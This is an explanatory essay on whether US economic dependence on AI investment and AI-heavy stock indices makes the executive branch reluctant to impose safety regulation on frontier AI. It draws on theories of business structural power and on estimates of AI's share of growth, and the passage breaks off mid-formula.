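# How economic dependence on AI affects the US executive branch's willingness to regulate it

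## The claim and the background needed to judge it

In September 2026 the heads of three leading US artificial intelligence companies asked the government for more oversight of their industry. President Donald Trump refused, though governments seldom turn down rules that the affected companies have requested. Dario Amodei of Anthropic began the exchange with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower development and a legal duty on companies to admit outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI sided with him. Trump called the danger a hoax and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). At the end of the month he said that AI leaders "have to self-police" (Kinnard, *'We can't stifle it'*, 2026).

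One explanation is economic dependence, a situation in which a country's growth, share prices or public revenue would fall noticeably if one industry shrank. AI investment accounted for roughly a third of US economic growth in 2026, by an ING estimate that ABC News cited in *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026). A president who slows such an industry risks a downturn, and voters will know whom to blame. Applied to the US executive branch (the president, the White House staff, and the departments and agencies under them), the claim has three parts:

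1. Dependence on AI lowers the executive's willingness to regulate it.
2. Officeholders who themselves own a stake in AI companies are less willing still.
3. Dependence has blocked or delayed safety rules for other industries in the past.

Any of these parts could be true without the others. A president who owned no shares could still fear a slump, and an official with a large holding in a tiny industry would have a personal motive even though the national economy didn't depend on that industry. The historical part is evidence about how governments behave in general, so it can make the claim about AI more or less believable but can't settle it.

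A broader version of the idea predates the September dispute. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI is "such a glittering prize" that people will find it very hard to restrain, a passage that Axios quoted in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He was describing the lure of future gains, which would tempt even a country with no AI industry. Economic dependence means that a country could lose something it already has, and this dependence should grow as the industry does.

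### What safety regulation could contain, and who can impose it

The United States has no federal law on how companies build, test or deploy frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan making this point and adding that no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong.

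Amodei's proposals roughly show what such a law might require. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he based his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he had added evaluators stationed inside the companies and limits on the pace of development. Another option is liability, a duty to pay for the harm a model causes.

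The executive can do a version of most of these things alone, usually a weaker one.

| Measure | What the executive can do without a new law | What needs Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Test models that developers submit voluntarily; require tests of models that agencies buy | A duty to submit every frontier model, and a general power to refuse release |
| Audits | Write audit terms into federal contracts | A right of access to every developer |
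| Incident reporting | Demand information under the Defense Production Act, though lawyers dispute how much | A permanent duty to report, with penalties |
| Limits on development | Approve a voluntary agreement among companies and protect it from antitrust suits | Binding limits on training or on the pace of improvement |
| Liability | Bring cases under existing consumer protection law | A new federal right to compensation |

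The division exists because an executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It applies to a private company only where a statute already gives an agency power over that company. Axios reported that when Trump issued an order against state AI laws, legal experts pointed out that agencies cannot go beyond their statutes and that Congress decides how to allocate federal money.

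Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, went through the statutes one by one. Their short answer to whether the executive could build a complete licensing system from them was no. The most useful partial substitute, in their ranking, was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president steer industry for the sake of "national defense", a phrase whose legal meaning Congress has repeatedly widened. Three of its powers matter here:

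- Under section 705 the president can demand information from companies. Joe Biden apparently relied on it in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs, their security and the results of their safety tests. Trump rescinded that order in 2025.
- Under section 708 the president can approve voluntary agreements among companies, which then have a defence against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues noted that such an agreement could set a pace for the growth of training runs.
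- Under Title I the president can allocate scarce materials. In theory the government could reserve advanced chips for developers that meet safety conditions, but no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

Lawyers disagree about what the act authorizes. Bullock and colleagues thought the public arguments against Biden's reporting rule were weak, though they conceded that such an aggressive peacetime use of section 705 was unusual. A brief from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University concluded that Biden had no statutory authority for parts of his order. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubted that any president could use the act to make companies submit models for vetting, since its power to collect information exists mainly to find weak points in supply chains. They also dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which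 Bullock and colleagues had listed among the promising options. They instead recommended a voluntary testing period run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit that already tests models with the developers' consent.

Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), takes a voluntary approach. Developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and under section 3(c) the order creates no mandatory licence. The law firm Jones Walker observed that oversight differs from observation in "the ability to say no", which the government lacks under this arrangement.

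Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as the moment when the voluntary scheme stopped being voluntary. Export law can apply even to a product sold at home. As Bullock and colleagues explain, showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, and a company that serves the general public would presumably struggle to screen out every foreign user. The Commerce Department can also notify a single company in writing that a particular action needs a licence. These rules generally don't cover software that anyone may freely download, so they are much weaker against openly released models.

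The remaining tool is procurement. In 2024 the Center for American Progress listed federal contracts and grants among the White House's tools for governing AI, but their terms bind only companies that want the money. Such powers also do not necessarily serve safety. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms, while the company was refusing to allow the technology to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

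If the executive does not impose a licence that it probably could not defend in court, that reveals little about its motives. Section 708 is a better test of its willingness to regulate. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult without government support, and the president could offer that support without compelling anyone. The president's attitude also matters for measures that only Congress can pass, because any bill needs either the president's assent or enough votes to override a veto. House Speaker Mike Johnson also largely deferred to the White House on AI regulation, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

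### How a few companies can move a stock index

Reports that "the market" rose or fell usually refer to an index, a single number that tracks the share prices of many companies. In the S&P 500, the best-known index of large US companies, each company's weight is roughly its share of the companies' combined stock market value. The percentage change in the index is the sum of each company's percentage price change multiplied by its weight.

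Suppose an index contains three companies. A is worth $700 billion, B $200 billion and C $100 billion, so their weights are 70%, 20% and 10%. If A falls by 10% while B and C each rise by 10%, A loses $70 billion and the other two gain $30 billion between them. The total falls from $1,000 billion to $960 billion, so the index drops 4% even though two of its three companies rose. If every company counted equally, the index would rise by about 3.3%.

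A company's weight also rises automatically when its value grows faster than that of the others in the index. If A doubles in value and the others stay flat, the index gains 70% and A's weight rises from 70% to 82%. A given percentage fall in A then lowers the index more than it would have before.

A rule that applies only to A therefore affects everyone whose savings follow the index, including people who never chose to invest in A. It can also affect companies outside the industry. Ivan Feinseth, an analyst at Tigress Financial, told ABC News that the AI boom had lifted construction firms and equipment makers, and that regulation could curb some of the growth and its benefits for the wider market.

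A stock index is a poor measure of the economy, though. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn over many years, some of it abroad, whereas gross domestic product counts what a country produces now. An industry could have a large weight in the index and employ few people. To establish dependence, one has to measure growth, share prices and public revenue separately.

### Structural power, instrumental power and capture

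ABC News reported that stocks slipped on the morning of Trump's "hoax" posts because a slower build-out could reduce demand for chips and data-centre construction materials. No company had to arrange this, and three of the industry's best-known executives were asking for the oversight that worried investors. This kind of influence is called structural power. An industry has it because governments fear the economic results of hurting it, whether or not anyone in the industry asks for anything.

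Instrumental power is influence an industry gets by acting, through lobbying, donations, hiring or personal access. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) recounts, for example, how Trump invited company leaders to the signing of an AI order in May 2026, and how the signing did not go ahead after a few last-minute calls. The order disclaimed any mandatory authority. According to Jones Walker, one objection came by phone from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The two kinds of power are hard to separate, because a caller who warns of a market fall is using personal access, but the warning works only if the listener already fears one.

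Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of an industry, or of some companies in it, at the public's expense. Lax rules can produce it, and so can strict rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking the second kind in October 2025, when he called its safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would draw more such accusations. Critics of the industry share the suspicion. Karpf (2026) supports regulation, but pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

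In September, Trump himself objected that strongly implemented regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, including Anthropic. The administration's allies opposed regulation because they predicted it would entrench Anthropic. A given rule can hardly do both, so the two predictions are incompatible, and only Trump's fits the dependence claim.

### What would count for the claim, and what against it

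Structural power is hard to test because it may leave no record. An official who drops an idea for fear of the market may never write it down, and anyone determined to believe the claim can read every failure to regulate as proof. Officials' stated reasons help only a little. In the opening section of his June order, Trump attributed American leadership to a refusal to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation, praised the growth in AI investment, and promised continued "global AI dominance". Fear of a downturn would explain those statements, but so would a dislike of regulation or rivalry with China.

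The better evidence comes from cases where the explanations predict different behaviour. If dependence restrains the executive, it should resist rules roughly in proportion to what they would cost investors, and accept those that cost little, such as incident reporting. An executive opposed to regulation on principle would resist both kinds of rule. Rivalry with China would lead the executive to keep tight controls on chip exports even when they hurt American chipmakers, whereas dependence would create pressure to loosen them. If officials hold back because they do not believe in the risks, a serious incident should change their policy even while the economy depends on AI as much as before. Evidence that officials softened a measure soon after share prices fell, or wrote privately that a rule was justified but would hurt the market too much, would also support the claim.

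Costly action against AI companies at a time of high dependence counts against the claim, and the June export controls may be an example. Reluctance to regulate that began before the dependence also counts against it. Trump campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order, so at least part of his position predates the 2026 growth figures.

An official's ownership of AI shares is weak evidence that the shares influence their decisions. Stronger evidence would come from comparing officials who hold AI shares with otherwise similar officials who do not, or from comparing one official's decisions before and after selling. A historical precedent supports the claim only if officials knew of the hazard, had the power to act, and held back for economic reasons. Cases in which a government regulated an equally important industry anyway deserve the same weight, because anyone who looked only at failures to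 regulate would find economic dependence behind all of them.

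## How much US growth and share-price gains rest on AI

AI-related companies made up nearly half the value of the S&P 500 in October 2026, and about ten of them account for most of the index's gains since late 2022. AI's share of economic growth is harder to measure. Published estimates for individual quarters of 2026 range from about zero to about 75%, largely because economists disagree about which spending counts as AI and whether to subtract imported equipment.

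### The weight of AI companies and their share of the gains

AI companies' share of the S&P 500 depends on which companies are counted. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) counts 41, with a combined weight of 48.68%. Its list, taken from Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan, includes 29 companies that work directly on AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. *The $42 Trillion AI Economy* (Hoffman, 2026), written for a broker-comparison site, uses a much looser test and counts 218 companies, which make up 62% of the index. A narrow count gives a much smaller share. Nvidia alone makes up about 8% of the index, and Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together add roughly 15%, according to a Bloomberg analysis that the Chinese news site ifeng summarized in *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026).

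All of these figures count each company's whole value, which comes partly from shops, advertising and cars. Servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* by three Federal Reserve Board economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). Bianco's 49% is therefore a fair measure of how far AI companies can move the index, but it overstates how much of the index's value comes from AI.

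By Bloomberg's count, ten AI-related companies accounted for more than half of the nearly $32 trillion in value that the S&P 500 added between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and November 3, 2026. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) covers all US public companies and attributes about two-fifths of the increase in their value to seven firms, whose value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half.

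Shorter periods give more extreme results. Goldman Sachs calculated in May 2026 that technology companies had supplied 85% of the S&P 500's 10% return for the year so far, and Nvidia alone 20%, according to *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain* (Lichtenberg, 2026). All other companies together therefore contributed about 1.5 percentage points. In October, the largest AI companies instead pulled the index down. It fell by about 1%, while a version that gives every company equal weight rose by about 5%. *How the AI Giants Made the Stock Market Look Weaker Than It Was* (Sohn, 2026) reports that this was the widest gap since April 2009.

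### Why one estimate is a third and another three-quarters

David Sacks said in May 2026 that AI had supplied 75% of growth in the first quarter, and argued that stopping AI would therefore halt the economy. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, showed how to get such a number from official data. Investment in information processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2.0% growth, or 76%. These categories include all office computers, drug companies' laboratory work, and imported equipment.

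Imports matter because of how statisticians compute gross domestic product:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Subtracting imports removes foreign goods already counted in the other categories of GDP. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, $75 million of it on imported equipment. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so GDP rises by $25 million. Economists often call the $75 million a "drag", which is a little misleading because buying the equipment adds nothing to American output but does not reduce it.

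Furman used the same 75% for the data-centre buildout as a whole. He put the imported share at close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and about 10% for construction. The computer share is high even though Nvidia is American, because companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make the chips, and much of the server assembly also happens abroad. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) found that servers imported in 2025 came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

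Soto and colleagues built a narrower measure that counts software, data centres, power facilities and computers but leaves out research and development. Each category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP in the previous quarter multiplied by its annualized growth rate. They then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. Because households buy some of those computers, they first multiplied the trade figures by capital goods' share of capital and consumer goods combined. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their first-quarter results, which readers can use to get from Sacks's figure to a much lower one in two steps.

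| What counts as AI, first quarter of 2026 | Percentage points of growth | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment, software, all research and development | 1.52 of 2.0 | 76% |
| Software, computers, data centres, power facilities | 1.18 of 2.1 | 56% |
| The same, minus 0.45 for net imports of computers and parts | 0.73 of 2.1 | 35% |

About half of the gap comes from the choice of categories and half from imports. The last row is close to ING's estimate of a third for 2026. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, put AI's contribution to recent growth at about 1.3 percentage points in November. His estimate is closer to the figure before imports are subtracted.

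AI spending's contribution to growth, net of imports, varies widely from quarter to quarter. In the last three months of 2025, AI spending added 0.75 percentage points and imports subtracted 0.61, for a net 0.14. Something similar happened in the third quarter of 2026. The first official estimate put growth at 3.4%, with investment in information processing equipment rising at an annual rate of 37.4% (Wiseman (2026), *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). After the November revision, the economist Menzie Chinn compared computer and software investment with imports of computers and chips and found that they roughly cancelled out (Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026)).

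That zero is probably too low. Analysts quoted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimated that imports subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from growth, and linked the surge in imports to a tariff due in December. Goods that companies import early to avoid a tariff may sit in warehouses, where statisticians count them as inventories rather than AI investment. Subtracting those goods from AI investment therefore understates AI's contribution to growth.

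The 35% figure may be too high, because spending of this kind also grew before the boom. In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, calculated that a similar set of categories contributed 0.4 points to growth in an average year between 2007 and 2019, and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. Only the excess, about 0.35 points before subtracting imports, can plausibly be due to AI. The 35% may also be too low. Carpinelli and colleagues pointed out that official statistics may miss some of the profit that American firms earn on chips made abroad, and an investment measure leaves out the AI services that finished data centres sell. When they measured technology industries' output instead of investment, they got about 40% of growth in the first half of 2025, while their measure of investment net of imports gave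 about 20% for the first nine months. However, the output figure includes a lot of ordinary computing work.

### A share of growth is not a share of GDP

Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that information processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP but 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. Both figures can be right because a category's contribution to growth depends on how much its spending changes. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of the economy, but it contributes almost nothing to growth in a quarter when it barely rises. A small category must grow very fast to contribute much. Bivens gave the example of data-centre construction, which had grown by about 40% in a year but added just 0.04 percentage points to GDP growth because it was only 0.1% of GDP.

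AI's share of growth also depends on how the rest of the economy is doing. If AI adds 0.7 points and total growth is 2.1%, its share is a third. If total growth falls to 0.7% while AI spending stays the same, its share rises to 100%. Politicians who want to present AI as indispensable can therefore cite the largest shares when overall growth is weak.

The share also doesn't measure how much growth would disappear without AI. Furman said in 2025 that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more. In November 2026 he tried to estimate the difference with FRB/US, a model of the economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. He compared the actual economy with one in which data-centre investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. He estimated that by the third quarter of 2026 the buildout had made GDP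 about 0.3% larger and unemployment about 0.1 points lower. Including the accompanying rise in share prices increased these effects to 0.6% and 0.3 points. The GDP figures are cumulative effects on the level of GDP since mid-2024, so they are small next to the shares of quarterly growth. Furman left out productivity gains, which he thinks have begun but are not large. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judged them small so far.

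There is some evidence that AI has displaced other investment. Furman found that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and that construction spending on factories dropped by 22% in a year. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, blamed this more on competition for construction workers and chips than on interest rates. If that is right, some of these workers and materials would go back to other projects in an AI slump, and the economy depends on AI less than it seems to. Bivens instead thought that tariffs, deportations and policy uncertainty had held back other investment, in which case no other investment would be ready to replace AI spending if it fell.

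### From a fall in AI shares to lost spending

Share prices affect the economy mainly through the wealth effect, the change in household spending that follows a change in the value of what households own. The calculation has four steps:

1. AI shares fall by half and all other shares stay where they are. With a weight of 48.68%, the AI companies pull the index down by about 24%.
2. US households own about $40 trillion in shares. If their holdings resemble the index, they lose just under $10 trillion.
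3. Households cut their yearly spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, which Bivens calls the standard estimate. That comes to about $200 billion.
4. This is about 0.65% of GDP.

Bivens calculated the $10 trillion differently. The market's price-earnings ratio, the price investors pay for a dollar of yearly company profit, was about 40. He assumed that it would return to 30, slightly above its long-run average, entirely through a fall in share prices. He thought that a loss of this size within a year would probably not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession.

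The third step matters most, because the result rises in proportion to it. Bivens estimated that housing wealth affects spending two to three times as much as share wealth does. If people cut their spending by 4 cents for each dollar lost on shares, the low end of that range for housing, they would spend $400 billion less, or 1.3% of GDP. That is better seen as a pessimistic bound than as a rival estimate for shares. Furman's model produces a smaller effect than Bivens's, with the stock boom adding only about 0.3% to GDP. This is partly because the model includes the central bank, which raises interest rates when spending grows and cuts them when it falls.

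### The investment and credit channels

A slump in AI shares would probably also reduce construction and equipment orders. Furman put total spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Spending above the earlier trend was 1.3% of GDP, and imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of GDP within that. If all of that extra spending stopped, foreign suppliers would bear most of the loss, and US production would directly fall by about 0.3% of GDP. Adding the 0.65% from the wealth effect brings the total US loss to about 1% of GDP.

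Bivens also got a figure near 1% when he rounded both effects up aggressively, and he thought that losing it quickly could bring the economy close to an outright recession. Furman is less worried. When he reversed both the buildout and the share gains in the model, growth fell by about half a point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which he described as "nothing resembling a recession". He warned that this is only one model.

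Neither calculation is very informative about credit. When shareholders finance a boom, as they mostly did in the 1990s, a crash makes them poorer but doesn't directly leave anyone with unpaid debts. Defaults in a boom financed by lenders can weaken banks and funds, which then lend less to everyone. Bivens saw little danger of this, because national figures still showed companies paying for investment out of profits.

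More detailed evidence has made that less reassuring. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026) reported that the major AI companies' capital expenditure began to exceed their operating cash flow in late 2025, and that they raised over $100 billion in new debt. It also described separate financing vehicles for data centres and hundreds of billions of dollars in future lease commitments that will not appear on balance sheets for years. By mid-October 2026, technology companies had issued $296 billion of investment-grade bonds that year, according to Bloomberg figures cited by ifeng. Their share of new high-yield bonds, which are riskier, had nearly tripled since 2025 to a record 19.7%. Lenders now also have a lot to lose, but these amounts are hard to convert into a percentage of GDP because that depends on who holds the debt and how much of it would go bad.

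### Comparison with the dot-com peak

Technology's share of the S&P 500 was well above its dot-com level by June 2026, according to The Business Times' *US tech stocks' market dominance presents new risks* (2026). Bianco found that market concentration in his 41 companies exceeded the peak in every earlier boom he charted except that of the nineteenth-century railways. His comparison somewhat overstates current concentration relative to the past, because he replaced the current group in a Bank of America chart with his own broader one but left the historical groups unchanged. But a Goldman Sachs economist whom Lichtenberg cited thought that concentration had not yet reached dot-com levels.

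Technology share valuations look less extreme than they did in the dot-com boom. In May 2026 technology shares cost about 25 times expected yearly earnings, compared with 58 times at the peak in 2000. The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, had risen by about 140% since ChatGPT came out, compared with 1,090% between the stock market debut of the browser company Netscape and March 2000. For the market as a whole, however, Bivens found that the price-earnings ratio was higher than at any other time, including 1929, except around 2000.

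Bivens also thought that AI investment was much smaller than the technology spending of the late 1990s, but his data on the AI boom covered only the first half of 2025. Furman wrote that by November 2026 the data-centre buildout had overtaken the telecom and fibre boom of that era as a share of GDP. AI shares would have to fall less than dot-com shares did to reach ordinary valuations, but each percentage point of the fall would lower the index more than it did in the dot-com crash.

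### What a safety rule would cost

All of these scenarios describe the end of the boom, and few safety rules would end it. If a rule lowered AI shares by 5%, the same four steps would give a 2.4% fall in the index, a household loss of about $1 trillion, and about $20 billion less spending, or 0.06% of GDP. The 5% is only an illustration, because the figures for weight, gains and growth measure the industry's size and not how its share prices respond to a particular rule. A testing requirement that delayed releases by a month would leave most of the demand for data centres in place, whereas a limit on training runs could cut orders for chips. A costly licence might raise the leaders' share prices by keeping out rivals. Ivan Feinseth, the Tigress Financial analyst, told ABC News that regulation was a concern but not a catastrophe, and he did not estimate its effect.

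An event study could get closer to an answer by measuring how much share prices moved after a piece of news, beyond what the wider market explains. But AI companies make up so much of the market that comparing them with the index would understate the effect of the news. If AI shares fall by 10% on news of a rule and nothing else moves, the S&P 500 falls by 4.9%, and a simple comparison attributes only a 5.1% fall to the rule. Researchers would have to compare AI companies with firms outside the industry, and even some of those now earn money from data centres.

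## Why governments avoid measures that investors may punish

Officials have to decide on safety rules even though nobody can yet say how much a particular rule would lower AI share prices. Several political scientists have argued that officials will usually side with investors, even if no company lobbies them. The argument dates from the 1970s and was about business as a whole, so it needs some adjustment to apply to a single industry.

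### A penalty that nobody has to organize

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom concluded that business has a "privileged position" that no other interest group shares, because governments in market economies cannot order companies to invest or hire and can only offer them incentives to do so. As Blokland explains in *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom reasoned that company managers largely control jobs, prices and growth, and that a depression or high unemployment can bring down a government, so every government considers the effects on business in everything from taxes to foreign policy. Lindblom wrote that an official who defers to business "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so", since understanding the job is enough.

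Five years later, in "The Market as Prison", Lindblom stressed that the penalty for reform is automatic. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates this with a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Some employers would lay people off and others would move abroad. Each would be protecting its own business, but the resulting unemployment would hurt the government as if they had planned it. Political parties foresee this, so they don't propose the measure. Similarly, an investor who sells Nvidia shares on news of a licensing bill need not care what happens to the bill.

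Lindblom did not think that business always wins. He also described instrumental power, which comes from companies' money, ready-made organizations and easy access to officials. And he suspected that business shapes what voters want, so that they rarely ask for anything it would strongly oppose. That suspicion makes his theory harder to test, because a lack of public demand for regulation can count as further proof of business power.

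A bigger difficulty is that policy changes while the constraint stays the same. In 1977, Lindblom had the impression that governments had been slowly gaining authority over business for decades. Blokland points out that the deregulation and privatization of the 1980s then reversed this trend. Private companies controlled most investment in both periods, so their control cannot by itself explain why governments became stricter in one and more lenient in the other.

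Existing law can also limit how far a government accommodates investors. Blokland's own example is Tesla's car factory in the German state of Brandenburg. State ministers courted Elon Musk, and Tesla was offered a subsidy of €1.14 billion. But the law required environmental tests and public appeals, which kept the company on provisional permits. The factory opened in March 2022, eight months after Tesla had planned to start production. The United States has no comparable law for frontier AI, so a president who wants to spare investors can do so by doing nothing.

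### Why officials need business confidence

The sociologist Fred Block explained this mechanism in more detail in a 1977 essay, *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Block was a Marxist, but he rejected the idea that capitalists jointly direct the state, and thought most of them understood little beyond their own profits. He argued that governments depend on them because "state managers", the people who run the government, need a reasonable level of economic activity, whatever their ideology. A slump reduces tax revenue and public support, makes borrowing harder, and may remove the government from power. Because private investors largely determine how active the economy is, their refusal to invest works as a veto of policy.

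Investors use this veto without meaning to, through what Block called business confidence. Each company judges whether a country is stable, whether taxes are likely to rise, and whether officials will interfere with its business. The sum of these judgements affects how much companies invest. Block traced what happens when a left-wing government wins an election and pursues major reforms:

1. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency.
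2. The government can drop its reforms at this point. If it continues, more money leaves the country, and the government imposes controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange.
3. The controls threaten individual companies, which cut investment.
4. Unemployment rises, goods run short, and the government loses its popularity and then often its office.

Block argued that businesses do not need to conspire against a government whose measures investors dislike, because their ordinary decisions are enough to paralyse it. He considered lobbying and donations a secondary source of business influence.

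His distinction between business confidence and the opinions of business leaders fits the AI dispute well. He thought that executives who spend a lot of energy on public policy become untypical of their class because they have to see the world as state managers do. Investors consider only how a policy will affect profits. This would explain why the September 2026 requests for oversight worried investors even though the companies' own heads made them. It also means that a president can face a sell-off even with the executives' consent.

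Block's theory makes exceptions for major wars and depressions. In a major war the government controls the movement of capital, and military orders matter more than private investment. In a depression companies are investing so little that the threat to invest less has little effect. If he is right, dependence should restrain a president most during an AI boom, and a crash would remove much of the restraint. He also expected that when officials give in to public pressure for regulation, they will choose a form that offends investors least and adds most to the officials' own power. For AI, that would favour voluntary schemes and broad discretionary powers over fixed legal duties.

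However, Block had in mind much larger reforms than a safety test. One of his examples was Chile under Salvador Allende, whose government frightened investors in every industry. Investors who disliked a rule for frontier AI could move their money into other American companies, which would offset some of the lost investment. A single industry therefore has a weaker veto over policy than business as a whole.

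### Taxes that leave investment unchanged

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to check whether the theory follows from its own assumptions. In the model, wage earners and owners of capital share what the economy produces, the owners divide their profit between investment and consumption, and the government sets taxes and transfers. If Lindblom and Block were right, any policy that shifted much income from owners to workers should reduce investment. Przeworski and Wallerstein found instead that, with the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between the two groups is compatible with continued private investment.

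A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the government taxes only the profits that companies pay out to their owners, at a rate *t*, and leaves reinvested profits alone. An owner who reinvests a dollar gives up 1 − *t* dollars of consumption today. If the investment earns a return *r*, the owner can consume (1 + *r*)(1 − *t*) dollars next year. The gain per dollar given up is

(1 + *r*)(1 − *t*) / (1 − *t*) = 1 + *r*

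With a 10% return and a 30% tax, the owner gives up 70 cents now for 77 cents next year, which is the same 10% gain as without the tax.

The result changes when investors expect a future tax. If there is no tax today but owners expect a 30% tax next year, reinvesting a dollar means giving up a full dollar now for 77 cents later, so they will prefer to take the money out before the tax begins. Once the tax is in force, reinvesting earns 10% again. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that the state does not depend on capital in a static sense but may in a dynamic one, because redistributive policies can reduce investment before they take effect. *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski 1995) extended the argument to capital that can move abroad and concluded that mobility constrains the state more only when investors expect taxes to rise.

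This is a serious objection to the idea that governments have no choice, but it only partly reassures a president, because the result concerns investment, not share prices. If a permanent tax takes 30% of everything a company will ever pay out, its shares should lose roughly 30% of their value even though it builds just as many data centres. An official who watches the stock market might therefore reject a tax that one who cared only about jobs and output could accept.

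Safety rules also differ from a tax on payouts because a duty to test each new model raises the cost of investing in new models, so it could reduce investment even after companies have adjusted to it. The government could offset that by paying for the tests. The lesson about anticipation applies better to safety rules, because companies may postpone projects until they learn what a rule will require. Years of argument over a licence could therefore reduce investment more than a licence that is introduced quickly and stays the same. Anticipation could also raise investment temporarily if developers hurry to train models before a limit takes effect.

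### Public attention and officials' beliefs

Lindblom and Block explain why business has power in general but say less about why it wins some disputes and loses others. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper proposed in 2011 that much depends on whether the public is paying attention. He studied the rules on who controls large companies, including takeover rules. Few voters or journalists follow this subject, so parties have little reason to develop expertise in it, and politicians see no electoral reward in fighting managers over it. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes his summary: "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. During a more populist period, Culpepper (2021) returned to the argument in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* and judged that the business world had changed but that quiet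 politics seemed "alive and well".

The September exchange between Trump and the company heads was front-page news, but details of regulation, such as the computing-power threshold in a testing rule or the terms on which an auditor may publish, will attract far fewer readers. Culpepper's theory predicts that companies will do best on such details, even if the public wins the argument about whether to regulate at all. Public attention does not always help regulators, however, because voters who follow AI closely enough to credit a president for a safety rule may also notice when the rule lowers their retirement savings.

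Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor, who studied British banking policy after the 2008 financial crisis, add that structural power depends on what officials believe will happen. Banks had long warned that higher capital requirements (the cushion banks must hold against losses) would raise costs and reduce lending. British authorities tightened the requirements anyway after the crisis. Bell and Hindmoor attribute this partly to officials taking such threats less seriously, and partly to greater expertise and independence at the Bank of England and other agencies. Public anger at the banks also contributed.

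If they are right, an industry can have more structural power than its economic weight justifies. For example, David Sacks's figure for AI's share of growth, 75%, is about twice the narrower estimate of 35%. A president who hears only the higher figure will fear a much deeper slump than one who hears the lower figure, even though the economy is the same.

### A decision rule with numbers

These ideas fit into a small decision rule. It is an illustration and not a finding from any of the works above. Suppose an official adopts a safety rule only if the harm averted that voters will credit to the official exceeds the market loss that they will blame on the official:

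*k* × *P* × *H* > *w* × *d* × *M*

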